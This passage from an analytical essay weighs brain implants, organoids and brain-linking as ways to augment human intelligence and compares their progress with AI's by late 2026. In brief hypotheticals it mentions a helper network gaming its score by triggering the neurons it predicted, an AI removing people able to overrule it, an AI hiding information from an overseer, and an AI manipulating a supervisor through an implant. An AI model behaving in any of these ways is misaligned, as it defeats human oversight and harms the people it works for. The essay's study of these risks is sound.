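The writers think the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, already makes predictions of this kind for other areas. They also note that a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, so a signal that reliably arrives early might gain influence.

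One proposal would connect the brain to an artificial helper network through 3,000 electrodes. Since the brain has about 80 billion neurons, this is like connecting to four units in an artificial network of 100 million. Its writers respond to concerns about so narrow a connection by arguing that the brain would also change as the helper network learned. When engineers train two artificial networks together, each adjusts to the other, so even a narrow connection between them may be enough.

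But joint training normally depends on an error signal that passes back through the connection. For each weight w in the helper network, the computer has to work out how a small change in it would affect the final error:

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂a × ∂a/∂w

Here a is the signal that the helper network sends to the brain, and E measures how badly the person does on the task. The computer can calculate the second factor, because it has the whole helper network in memory. The first factor is how a change in the signal would affect the person's performance, which depends on everything the brain does with the signal. Recordings of a few thousand neurons aren't enough to calculate it. Another advocate of this kind of device suggests that the brain must produce its own error signals, perhaps as spikes that travel backwards into a neuron's input branches, or in the activity of inhibitory cells. The same writer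 admits that these signals might be too subtle to find in time.

Engineers could instead score the network on whether its predictions come true, but the network could make them come true by stimulating the neurons it predicted would fire. Its predictions would then always be right, even if they were useless to the person. Engineers could switch off the stimulation at intervals and check the predictions against the brain's natural activity. A network that passed this check would predict that activity well, but it might still not help anyone reason better.

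The writers also hope to speed up thinking. They calculate that a step that takes the brain 70 milliseconds would take a computer 0.7. But if a train of thought had ten such steps and the network took over one, the total would fall only from 700 milliseconds to about 631. The writers accept that a person can't keep pace with a computer while any part of her runs on neurons. They imagine more and more of her thinking moving to the computer until it could run a copy of her mind. They also worry that a network already trained on internet text might distort the person's own ideas.

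In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Benson-Tilsen lists a similar device, which would predict activity between a tenth of a second and five seconds ahead. He also describes a simpler one that Milan Cvitkovic suggested to him. A computer would put the brain's signals through many different fixed mathematical functions, and the brain would learn to use any results that helped. This device requires only the lowest grade of understanding, which is knowing where to put the electrodes, while the prediction network also requires an input-output model. Nobody knows which location would help with reasoning in general.

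The proposal suggests some tests that would not need a patient. One would connect two artificial networks and count how many connections the second needs before it improves the first. Another would repeat DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game *Pong*, to see whether the neurons learn faster when given predictions. Success would show that neurons can use the predictions, though only in a task with quick feedback.

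### How much data the network would need

For a rough idea of how long the network would take to learn, the writers assume it needs as much data as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its main training text came to 570 gigabytes, or about 5 × 10¹² bits. If each of 3,000 electrodes records one neuron, and the computer notes ten times a second whether each neuron is firing, the calculation is:

time = 5 × 10¹² bits ÷ 30,000 bits per second ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

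The stated time is 17 years, but a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the correct figure is 5 years. The time is inversely proportional to the number of working channels.

| Channels | Where the number comes from | Continuous recording needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Electrodes working in Neuralink's second participant | About 40 years |
| 1,024 | All the electrodes on Neuralink's N1 | About 15 years |
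| 3,000 | The proposal | About 5 years |
| 25,000 | Neuralink's goal for 2028 | About 8 months |

The calculation also treats a stored bit of text as equal to a bit of neural activity, but both figures overstate the information carried. A computer stores each character of English in about eight bits, although the character carries only about one bit of information. A neuron that fires five times a second, in spikes of about a millisecond, is firing in only one reading out of 200, so each reading carries about 0.045 bits on average. With both corrections, 3,000 channels would need about 13 years. If each reading instead showed whether the neuron had fired in the previous tenth of a second, it would carry nearly one bit, and the channels would need less than 8 months.

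Even a correct count of bits would not show that the network could learn the task. A language model receives whole sentences, but this network would receive signals from only 3,000 neurons, a tiny sample of the activity that determines what those neurons do next. The writers themselves compare predicting the neurons' activity to predicting a single random pixel in a video. They also note that the set of neurons involved in an idea may change faster than the network can track. Engineers could correct a drifting speech decoder by asking the user to repeat known sentences, but they have no equivalent set of known thoughts for correcting this network.

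### Wires within one brain

Benson-Tilsen proposes connecting parts of the brain to each other without an artificial network. In what he calls prosthetic connectivity, one set of electrodes detects when neurons in one part of the brain fire, and a wire or radio link passes each signal to a second set, which stimulates neurons elsewhere. The device does no calculation, so nobody has to write the code that he considers the fundamental problem with BCIs. The neurons at both ends would learn to use the connection.

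He expects a benefit because long connections already take up much of the brain. In his overview of amplification methods, he says that white matter makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Fast axons are thick, so there is no room to connect every pair of distant areas. If a lack of space limited how much wiring could evolve, engineers might add more in a more compact form. However, the share of white matter rises with brain size across mammals, so the human figure may partly reflect the geometry of a large brain.

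It isn't clear that wires are more compact than axons, and Benson-Tilsen marks the claim as needing a citation. The flexible thread described earlier measures 0.04 by 0.005 millimetres and has 16 electrodes, so its cross-section is 12.5 square micrometres per channel. A typical axon between the hemispheres is about a micrometre thick, with a cross-section of about 0.8 square micrometres. Neurons fire slowly by electronic standards, so one optical fibre could carry the signals of many thousands of them in turn, but the electrodes at each end would still take up space.

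The number of connections is a bigger problem. Benson-Tilsen thinks at least a million are necessary, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Even a million wires would add only about half a per cent to the more than 200 million axons that connect the two hemispheres.

Fewer wires might be enough to connect two areas that have little direct contact. The neuroscientists Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated that a typical pair of cortical areas shares about 6,200 axons if both are in the same hemisphere, and about 1,300 if they are in opposite hemispheres. Adding ten thousand wires would more than double either number. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands could noticeably change how someone thinks if they joined areas that had almost no link before. For example, wires from the prefrontal cortex to the visual cortex might let a person learn to perceive patterns in her own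 thinking. Wires from the motor cortex to the prefrontal cortex could let circuits that assemble long sequences of movement help assemble long arguments.

He also answers Bostrom's point that a screen could deliver the same information. On a screen with thousands of flickering squares, the person would have to keep finding the relevant ones, and each square would stimulate different neurons as her eyes moved, whereas a wire always reaches the same few neurons. This is a reasonable argument for data with no natural spatial layout, but it doesn't show that the visual cortex would extract anything the prefrontal cortex could not already use.

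A wire with an electrode at each end is also a poor copy of an axon.

| | Natural long-range axon | Electrodes joined by a wire |
|---|---|---|
| Cells it reaches | Those on which it forms synapses | Any excitable cells near the stimulating tip, often hundreds |
| Message | Can have different effects at different synapses | The same pulse for every cell |
| Signals back to the sender | Receiving cells can regulate the synapse | None, unless engineers add a wire in the other direction |
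| Chemistry | Releases neurotransmitters, which can act in several ways | Supplies only current |

Benson-Tilsen worries that the missing return signals may be important for learning. He also asks whether electrodes can inhibit neurons as well as excite them. Being unable to inhibit them directly may matter less, because most long axons in the cortex are excitatory and inhibit distant areas by activating inhibitory cells there.

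His other doubts are about the brain itself. Its neurons may already be close to the limit of what they can compute, or it may already have every long connection it can use. People may need better methods of thinking rather than better wiring, though he notes that this would not explain why differences in intelligence are partly inherited. No one knows what makes signals from one brain area act as commands to another rather than as information it can ignore. Damage from millions of electrodes is another obstacle.

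One animal experiment suggests that an artificial connection can at least change the brain. In 2006 Fetz's laboratory reported using a small circuit to detect spikes at one site in a monkey's motor cortex and stimulate a second site after each spike. After a day or more, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those produced by stimulating the second, and in some cases the change lasted over a week. Timing alone had apparently strengthened the brain's natural connections. But the experiment did not test whether the monkeys did anything better. Neurons that fire together strengthen their connection whether or not it helps, so a person with such an implant would still need feedback to keep only the useful changes.

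Surgeons would need to know only where two brain areas are to join them, but choosing a pair that would improve reasoning probably requires some knowledge of the circuits. Benson-Tilsen does not recommend trying any of this without much more study, beginning with animals, and calls it "all pure speculation". If people ever tried it, he would switch on a few connections at a time, so that any harm showed up while it was small.

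He also proposes using the electrodes to save a thought. The person would press a button to record the activity of many neurons, and later play the pattern back. The hippocampal experiments were a little like this, but the computer chose the patterns based on whether the patient had remembered a picture. A recording of one idea may leave out most of it, and the same neurons may represent something different a month later.

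### Linking people

Another person's brain can already reason, so joining two people avoids the problem of building something useful to connect to. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a proposal from 2026, would do this with a program that translates between them:

1. Each person wears a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces touch sensations, while the program learns which brain activity goes with which sights, sounds and touches.
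2. The program learns to predict from brain activity what the person will say or write, at first a second ahead and later ten seconds or more.
3. A shared translator connects the two people. A separate decoder detects when one of them intends to send something, so that neither broadcasts everything.
4. They talk about interesting subjects while sending signals, and use speech to correct misunderstandings. One might try to send the structure of a related molecule, for instance, and learn that the other had understood "caffeine".

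Under the proposal, the pair should be able to exchange more than ordinary speech allows after about four months. The fourth step is the best part of the plan because it provides the frequent feedback that animals needed to learn a new channel. But speech can correct only what the two people can put into words, and the link is supposed to be most valuable for what they can't.

The second step has the weakest evidence. When a reader asked whether anyone had decoded speech seconds before a person said it, the proposal's author cited a study with 45 per cent accuracy for anticipated speech, compared with 68 per cent for speech at the time. The reader pointed out that the 68 per cent came from identifying which of ten short phrases a person had been told to say. The author admitted misreading the study and promised to correct the proposal, but still expected far more electrodes to solve the problem.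 More electrodes may not be enough, because a person in conversation, unlike someone who has just been given a phrase to say, may not have chosen her words ten seconds in advance.

The author assumes about a million times the resolution of a 256-electrode implant, or some 256 million channels. Reaching that number from Neuralink's 1,024 channels would take about 18 doublings. That would take more than a century at the rate channel counts in human implants have grown since 2004, or 12 years at the much faster rate Neuralink has set as its goal.

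The author estimates that, if the hardware existed, a group of ten linked people would have about a 30 per cent chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", a decisive step to protect humanity from dangerous AI. The author considers psychosis the main risk. He or she is 75 per cent confident of preventing hallucinations and similar immediate effects and, if that works, 80 per cent confident of preventing psychosis that develops more slowly through learning. Together, these estimates give a 60 per cent chance of avoiding both. Few people would accept those odds, and a psychotic group with greater abilities might be dangerous to others.

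Benson-Tilsen thinks linking people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections as wiring up one brain, which makes it worth trying soon. But he doubts it would make people much better at philosophical problems, because two people who share ideas more quickly may still both lack the idea they need.

A translator requires a suitable location in each brain and an input-output model of each person. The faster version of the proposal, in which the program adapts to what each brain needs, also requires knowing how neurons learn, which is part of the circuit mechanism.

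### Brain tissue outside the skull

Neurons in a laboratory would have no thoughts of their own to send, but they might provide extra capacity. Scientists can grow stem cells into brain organoids, small clusters of living brain tissue. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares adding organoids, a computer or both to a person's brain. The paper presents a mathematical model and reports no experiment. In simplified form, it gives the person's total capacity as:

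capacity = brain + organoid + computer

Kitamura assumes that the organoid and the computer can both grow without limit, but that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the person's sense of identity, and that a computer raises doubt about whether her decisions are still her own. Kitamura also assumes that the brain must do any processing that determines whether consent is valid, and that it can handle only a limited amount of information from the computer. A person therefore could not use unlimited computing power and still give meaningful consent to the results.

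A hybrid of an organoid and a computer needs less added tissue than an organoid alone to reach the same capacity. If a person's brain has a capacity of 100 units and she wants 150, she could add an organoid of 50, or an organoid of 20 and a computer of 30. Kitamura concludes that the hybrid reduces the risk to identity, and that people would eventually need either added tissue or a hybrid to keep up with AI that improves exponentially.

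These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. Capacities add up only if the parts can work together, and a large organoid with a narrow connection to the brain would be as hard to use as a large computer with the same connection. Kitamura limits information flow to the computer but counts the organoid as part of the brain, which is doubtful if it sits outside the body and communicates through electrodes. The hybrid also only postpones the risk to identity, because in the model the organoid must keep growing to keep pace with AI.

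Present organoids are far too small for this. They have no blood supply, so oxygen cannot reach the centre of a large one, and they stop growing at roughly 5 millimetres across. At the density of human cortex, a sphere of that size would contain about 2 million neurons, or 1/8,000 of the number in a person's cortex. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main additional obstacle is growing tissue that is useful for thinking, though he takes some encouragement from DishBrain. He also mentions putting more than 100 million new neurons into the brain itself, which would require complex and risky surgery. A reader who had studied such methods for several years replied that wiring neurons correctly into an adult brain is even harder, and that misconnected neurons can be worse than too few.

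Surgeons could attach an organoid knowing only where to put the electrodes. To grow one that helped with reasoning, scientists would probably have to know much more about how the brain works, including how it organises its circuits as it develops. A normal brain organises them over years, while controlling a body and learning from the world.

### Why evolution has not already done it

If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without a disadvantage, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose raised intelligence does not last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, any change that evolution could have made to the human brain but did not must have been neutral or harmful to reproduction overall. A change that raises intelligence must therefore either have some disadvantage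 or be one that evolution could not reach.

The law is a good reason to distrust a device that only makes a healthy brain more active, since genes can already adjust how readily neurons fire. It has little bearing on treating an injury, because the injured state is not a product of evolution. It is also a weaker objection to these proposals, which use things that could not have evolved in animals, such as metal wires, radios, silicon chips, links between two skulls, and parts of a brain kept outside the body.

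Some old disadvantages have also stopped mattering. The brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. A change that raised this by a tenth would require about half a slice of extra bread a day. That could be serious in a famine but is trivial for most people in rich countries. People may also accept trade-offs that evolution did not favour, such as giving up a little physical strength or having fewer children in order to think better.

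Another of Benson-Tilsen's readers objects that the law assumes evolution has finished. If people were still competing to outwit each other, intelligence might have been rising, and some useful changes might not have had time to spread. This objection weakens the law further. But an exception to the law shows only that a gain is possible. Even if evolution could not have produced wires, they could still be useless.

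### A dispute over what the experiments show

In his overview, Benson-Tilsen dismisses ordinary BCIs as too weak. The reader who warned him about misconnected neurons thought he was underrating them. The reader argued that the modest results of human trials don't show the limits of the technology, because the trials have been very cautious and have concentrated on the senses and movement, which neuroscientists understand best but which have the least to do with intelligence.

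Benson-Tilsen replied that his doubts had always rested on the lack of a computer program worth connecting to a brain, not on those trials. He thought evolution had produced far more of what makes intelligence work than programmers had. He still saw a case for wiring parts of a brain together and for linking people's brains, though he thought the number of connections would limit both.

The reader then described a program that might work. The cortex contains columns of roughly 100 neurons each, and the reader believed that a simple artificial network with 10,000 to 100,000 adjustable numbers could do 80 to 90 per cent of what a column does. Because particular skills depend heavily on particular areas, engineers might need to enlarge only the 5 per cent of the brain most important for mathematics, perhaps tenfold. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, so 5 per cent of it contains about 8 million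 columns. Adding nine artificial copies of each would require 0.7 to 7 trillion adjustable numbers, which is large but not absurd for a computer.

The reader acknowledged that the difficult part is getting the connections between columns right. That requires understanding the circuit mechanism, so this proposal needs more knowledge of the brain than the helper network or the wires. It also depends on whether a simple network can stand in for a column. Researchers could test this in an animal by silencing some columns, replacing them with artificial ones and seeing whether the animal could still do a task it had learned.

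The two also disagree partly because Benson-Tilsen's standard is extreme. He wants to create people seven standard deviations above the average in problem-solving, which he puts at about one person in a trillion, and he expects to do it by choosing or editing genes before birth. An implant that made a good mathematician slightly better would fall short of that standard but would still be augmentation. His question about what the computer should calculate also applies to this smaller goal, and the reader's artificial columns are so far only a suggestion.

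## Implants compared with building superhuman AI

Most proposals for adding thinking capacity depend on an artificial network, which raises the question of why anyone should attach that network to a person. In 1993, Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building pure AI, but AI has mostly advanced faster since then. AI systems now write software and solve hard mathematical problems, though nobody has yet shown one that outperforms the best humans across most cognitive work. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better.

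### What the builders start with and need to know

A person who gets a brain implant can already set goals, understand speech and learn from a few examples, so the implant only has to add to what their brain can do. But it has to work with a brain that no engineer designed. AI developers start with a network that can do nothing useful, but they can change any part of it.

AI developers started without a full model of the brain. In an essay for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that programmers might borrow enough of the brain's basic principles without copying its biological details. Today's systems borrow the general idea of a network of neurons and get most of their ability from training on large amounts of data.

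Developers also don't fully understand the networks they train. They choose the structure, the data and a measure of error, and the computer adjusts billions of weights. A researcher who wants to know how those weights produce an answer faces much the same problem as Jonas and Kording did with their microprocessor. Machine learning therefore works without understanding for both AI and implants, but it works better for AI because the computer can adjust every connection in the network, which it can't do in a brain.

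Understanding may matter more for safety than for performance. Bostrom preferred a mathematical route to AI because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. He thought relying on brute computing power was worse because it could succeed without that understanding.

### Cycles, scale, cost and testing

An AI developer can change the software around a model and test it within hours, though training a large model takes much longer. Implant software can also change quickly. Neuralink's engineers built several new features during a 72-hour visit to one participant. The hardware changes slowly. Neuralink first implanted the N1 in January 2024, and Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) still describes the N1 as part of the company's latest system. A successor was in development by January 2026, according to IBTimes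 UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026). Vance points out that Noland Arbaugh, as the first recipient, got the worst implant the company would ever make. He would need another operation to get new hardware, while someone who uses AI through a phone gets a better model without doing anything.

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Every implant needs its own operation, and a surgeon can't copy one person's improved thinking into someone else.

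Both routes are expensive. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, $650 million would cover about 1,080 researchers for 250 working days. But a company can buy AI in small amounts and stop if it doesn't help, whereas an implant developer has to pay for years of trials before it can sell anything.

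According to Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, Neuralink had to refine the implant, the surgical robot and the software in an early feasibility study before it could move to a pivotal trial. Silverman notes that approval will not follow automatically even if Neuralink's LINK trial succeeds. Healthy users would come later still, because Neuralink plans to explore voluntary enhancement after the implant has proved consistently safe in patients. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss.

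Outsiders have less power to check an AI system than an implant. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent almost three months in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The slower testing of implants is partly an advantage, because a faulty implant mainly harms someone who agreed to have it, while a faulty AI system could harm many people who never consented.

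### Rates of progress up to late 2026

METR also measures AI progress by timing people on a large set of tasks, then working out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the index's latest record.

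The most regularly published figure on implants is the number of people with Neuralink's device, which Reuters and Silverman both report from company announcements.

| Measure | Dated figures | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI: length of task completed half the time | METR's original plot, updated on 20 November 2026 | Doubled every four months in the original; some abilities still growing exponentially |
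| AI: record on Epoch's index | 169 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026) | 5 points in about two months |
| AI: success of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026; 46% in October | Doubled in seven months |
| AI: new computing capacity added each quarter | 2024 to 2026 | Doubles every nine months |
| Implants: people with Neuralink's device | 3 at the end of 2024; 12 in September 2025; 21 in January 2026; more than 30 in November 2026 | Tenfold in 23 months |
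| Implants: electrodes on the N1 | 1,024 in January 2024; 1,024 in November 2026 | No change |
| Implants: best cursor score | 8.0 bits a second in 2024; more than 10 by January 2026 | Up by at least a quarter |

The number of participants has doubled about every seven months, but that doesn't measure what the device can do. The best cursor score is slightly above the 8 to 10 bits a second that Neuralink gives as the average for people using a mouse, so the gain for a healthy person would be small.

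Neuralink took 34 months to get from its first human implant to approval for a pivotal trial. If the length of task an AI could complete doubled every four months, it would have grown about 360-fold in that time. This does not mean AI became 360 times more intelligent, because equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

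Another objection is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmarks with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. This is a good reason to distrust the steepest extrapolations. But OpenAI's figures still show that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models.

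Judgement remains a weakness of AI models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophical problem-solving is the ability Benson-Tilsen most wants to strengthen in people, so smarter humans would still have something to add.

AI helps to build its successors, an advantage that the table leaves out and that no implant yet has. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It considers both figures very uncertain, partly because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's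 researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away. That is a possibility, but METR did not forecast it.

### The case for merging

Some people see faster progress in AI as a reason to join it. Erler and Müller summarise Elon Musk's argument that AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are "much less clear".

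*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* lists several things that merging with AI might mean, because its author, the blogger niplav, could not find a clear account. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. One option is to show a person possible outcomes, read their reactions from their brain, and have the AI pursue the outcomes they rate highest. Another is to let people with implants do the long-term planning while the AI handles the short-term steps. A third is to let a person's brain directly overrule the AI's choice of action.

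If the AI took its goals from a human brain, it could optimise for the wrong thing, because a brain may not keep its ultimate values separate from its habits and passing wishes. If humans did the planning, they would limit the system's speed. If the AI had goals of its own, it would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could overrule it. Merging would therefore be safe only if the AI were already aligned, and alignment is the problem that merging was supposed to solve.

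The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then head of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, urged governments and scientists to pursue a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and lasting devices for manipulating the brain. The journalist John Horgan discusses the proposal in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*. Koch thought magnetic stimulation from outside the skull would not be enough, because boosting brain power required monitoring and controlling individual neurons. Future implants might then let people acquire "novel skills and facts without even trying".

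Horgan replied that scientists would first have to work out the neural code, the way brain activity represents perceptions, memories and decisions. Koch had told him years earlier that there might be no universal code, and that brains create new codes as needed. Speech decoders have since worked without anyone working out the code, but Horgan's objection is much stronger against writing a skill into the brain, which requires knowing what to write. More money could pay for better electrodes and larger trials, but would not by itself supply that knowledge.

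A different argument concerns values. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that superhuman minds built like human brains would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before an AI with general human-level ability. These minds could be people with implants, or digital copies or simulations of brains. An enhanced person would at least start with human attachments and a conscience, whereas an AI gets its goals from its training. That person might then work on making AI safe.

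But human values differ, and some are bad. An implant could also change its user's values, or let whoever writes its software influence her. niplav worries that enhanced people might become "drunk with power" or lose their bearings when they discover that the world is very different from what they had thought. niplav also observes that the people now building potentially dangerous AI are mostly very intelligent already. If they lack wisdom rather than intelligence, raising intelligence would not necessarily help.

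### Horses and cars

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the first Model T car. Engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but they would build the car first, even if the horse project started two to twenty years earlier, because a car does not have to work with a horse's body.

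The comparison with horses and cars helps explain why starting with a working mind can become a handicap. It is less useful for judging whether augmentation is worthwhile, because augmented people, unlike horses, could help design the technology that might surpass them and decide how it is used. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and favour augmenting humans, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger. But they don't expect those people to compete with superintelligence, and they say augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research.

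### How long a doubling of human speed would last

niplav's main objection is that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its network and analyse its decisions. An implant might let her do these things faster, but it offers no new method of making the AI safe. Suppose it makes her twice as fast at supervising. When the AI doubles in size, speed or intelligence, her advantage has gone.

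If AI doubles every d months and an implant multiplies her speed once by k, the advantage lasts:

time = d × log₂ k

With a doubling every four months, a person who became twice as fast would lose that gain relative to AI in four months, and someone who became ten times as fast would lose it in about 13 months.

The argument assumes that the implant improves her only once. If implants kept improving, the result would depend on how fast they improved compared with AI. Electrode counts in human implants have doubled about every six years since 2004. Even on the very generous assumption that each doubling also doubled her speed, the ratio of AI's ability to hers would still grow about sevenfold a year, compared with eightfold without the implant.

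niplav's example also assumes that AI ability keeps doubling and that the work of supervising it grows in proportion, but neither has to be true. A person can often check a proof in much less time than it takes to find one, and she can use a second AI system to help. If governments or technical limits stopped AI from improving, the gain from doubling her speed would last. The example also puts human speed and AI ability on a single scale, though Fithian's results show how hard it is to say what one doubling of AI ability is worth. The example is a convincing reason to doubt that one good implant would let people keep up indefinitely. A temporary gain could still be useful, because four extra months of careful supervision could matter a great deal if they came at the right time.

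### When the person becomes the bottleneck

While an AI system is worse than people at a task, a person can improve its results by correcting its mistakes. Once the AI is better than people, the person is slower than the AI and perhaps less accurate.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for an AI and one for a person. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its share drops to about 5 minutes and the whole job takes about 65 minutes, nearly all of it the person's work. An implant that doubled the person's speed would then cut the total to about 35 minutes. The implant would save nearly half the total time, compared with 5% before the AI sped up, so it has become much more valuable. But if the AI could also do the person's share 100 times faster, the whole job would take 6 minutes.

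niplav expects translation to add to the delay, because advanced systems may reason with concepts that people lack and then have to explain themselves in human terms. Chess has already gone through something like this. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little from human advice.

One reply is that people may want oversight more than speed. A hospital might prefer to pay for a treatment plan that a doctor has checked, even if the check takes half an hour. OpenAI says companies will have to solve new technical and governance problems to maintain human oversight as AI research accelerates. But a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, so oversight would probably need rules that bind every company.

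A person can give or refuse approval through a screen, so this reply supports human involvement more than it supports implants. niplav suggests that an implant could help with "approval-directed" AI, a proposed kind of AI that does what its overseer would approve of. With a direct link, the overseer might follow the system's reasoning as it happened and notice an undesirable thought, such as an attempt to hide information, but only if the system slowed down enough for her to follow it.

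If the implant linking a supervisor to an AI also wrote signals into her brain, the AI might use it to control her. People have long experience of resisting manipulation by speech, but none of resisting it at the level of neurons. An implant that only recorded would avoid this risk, though the AI could still mislead her through what it chose to show her, as it could on a screen.

### How each route affects the other

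AI is already improving implants. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how Neuralink trained models on its participants' recordings so that a decoder no longer has to learn each task from scratch. In one experiment, the company moved a model from its ninth participant to its second, leaving 99 per cent of the weights unchanged, and the model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. This suggests that people's motor signals are more alike than the need for individual calibration implies, although the evidence is a single transfer that the company reported itself.

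Better AI also makes a slow brain-computer link more useful, as with Neuralink's Grok agent. However, Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that the company tried the new features with only one participant and has not published detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

AI may speed up neuroscience, much as software made the MICrONS wiring map possible, but it can't shorten the time it takes to learn whether an electrode lasts ten years. If half of a twelve-year programme were spent following patients after surgery, those six years would remain even if AI made analysis and design instant.

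Work on implants could also advance AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores beliefs and skills, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before biologists could finish the work. Smarter people would also speed up AI research directly, since it would be hard to restrict implants to those working on safety.

If implants speed up all researchers equally, they do not change which kind of work finishes first. Suppose making AI safe needs 12 more years of research at the present pace, and building superhuman AI needs 10. If implants double everyone's speed, the times become 6 and 5 years, and superhuman AI still arrives before it can be made safe. If only the safety researchers have implants, they finish in 6 years, four years before superhuman AI is built. niplav thinks a company with a strong lead in implants could arrange this by supplying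 only organisations that work on alignment. Neuralink would have to turn away most of its possible customers to do so.

Bostrom agrees that enhancing people would bring machine superintelligence sooner, and he doesn't think it would let anyone keep up with the machines. In The Conversation, though, he calls enhancing people first perhaps the most attractive path, because more competent people would manage the transition. For this to work, enhancement has to improve judgement as well as speed, and improve it more for safety work than for building AI. In the example, if safety researchers avoided enough false starts to cut their work from 12 years to 8, then at double speed they would finish in 4 years, a year before the AI was built. But if the people building AI avoided false starts too, they might keep their lead. Bostrom's discussion includes genetic engineering and better institutions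 but doesn't mention implants.

A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* doubts that implants good enough to extend the brain will arrive before AI reaches general human ability, and the rates of progress in 2026 support that doubt. A slowdown in AI would give implants more time, but it would have to be long. A two-year pause would be shorter than the 34 months Neuralink needed to reach a pivotal trial with a device for paralysis, and no company has begun testing an implant meant to make healthy people think better.
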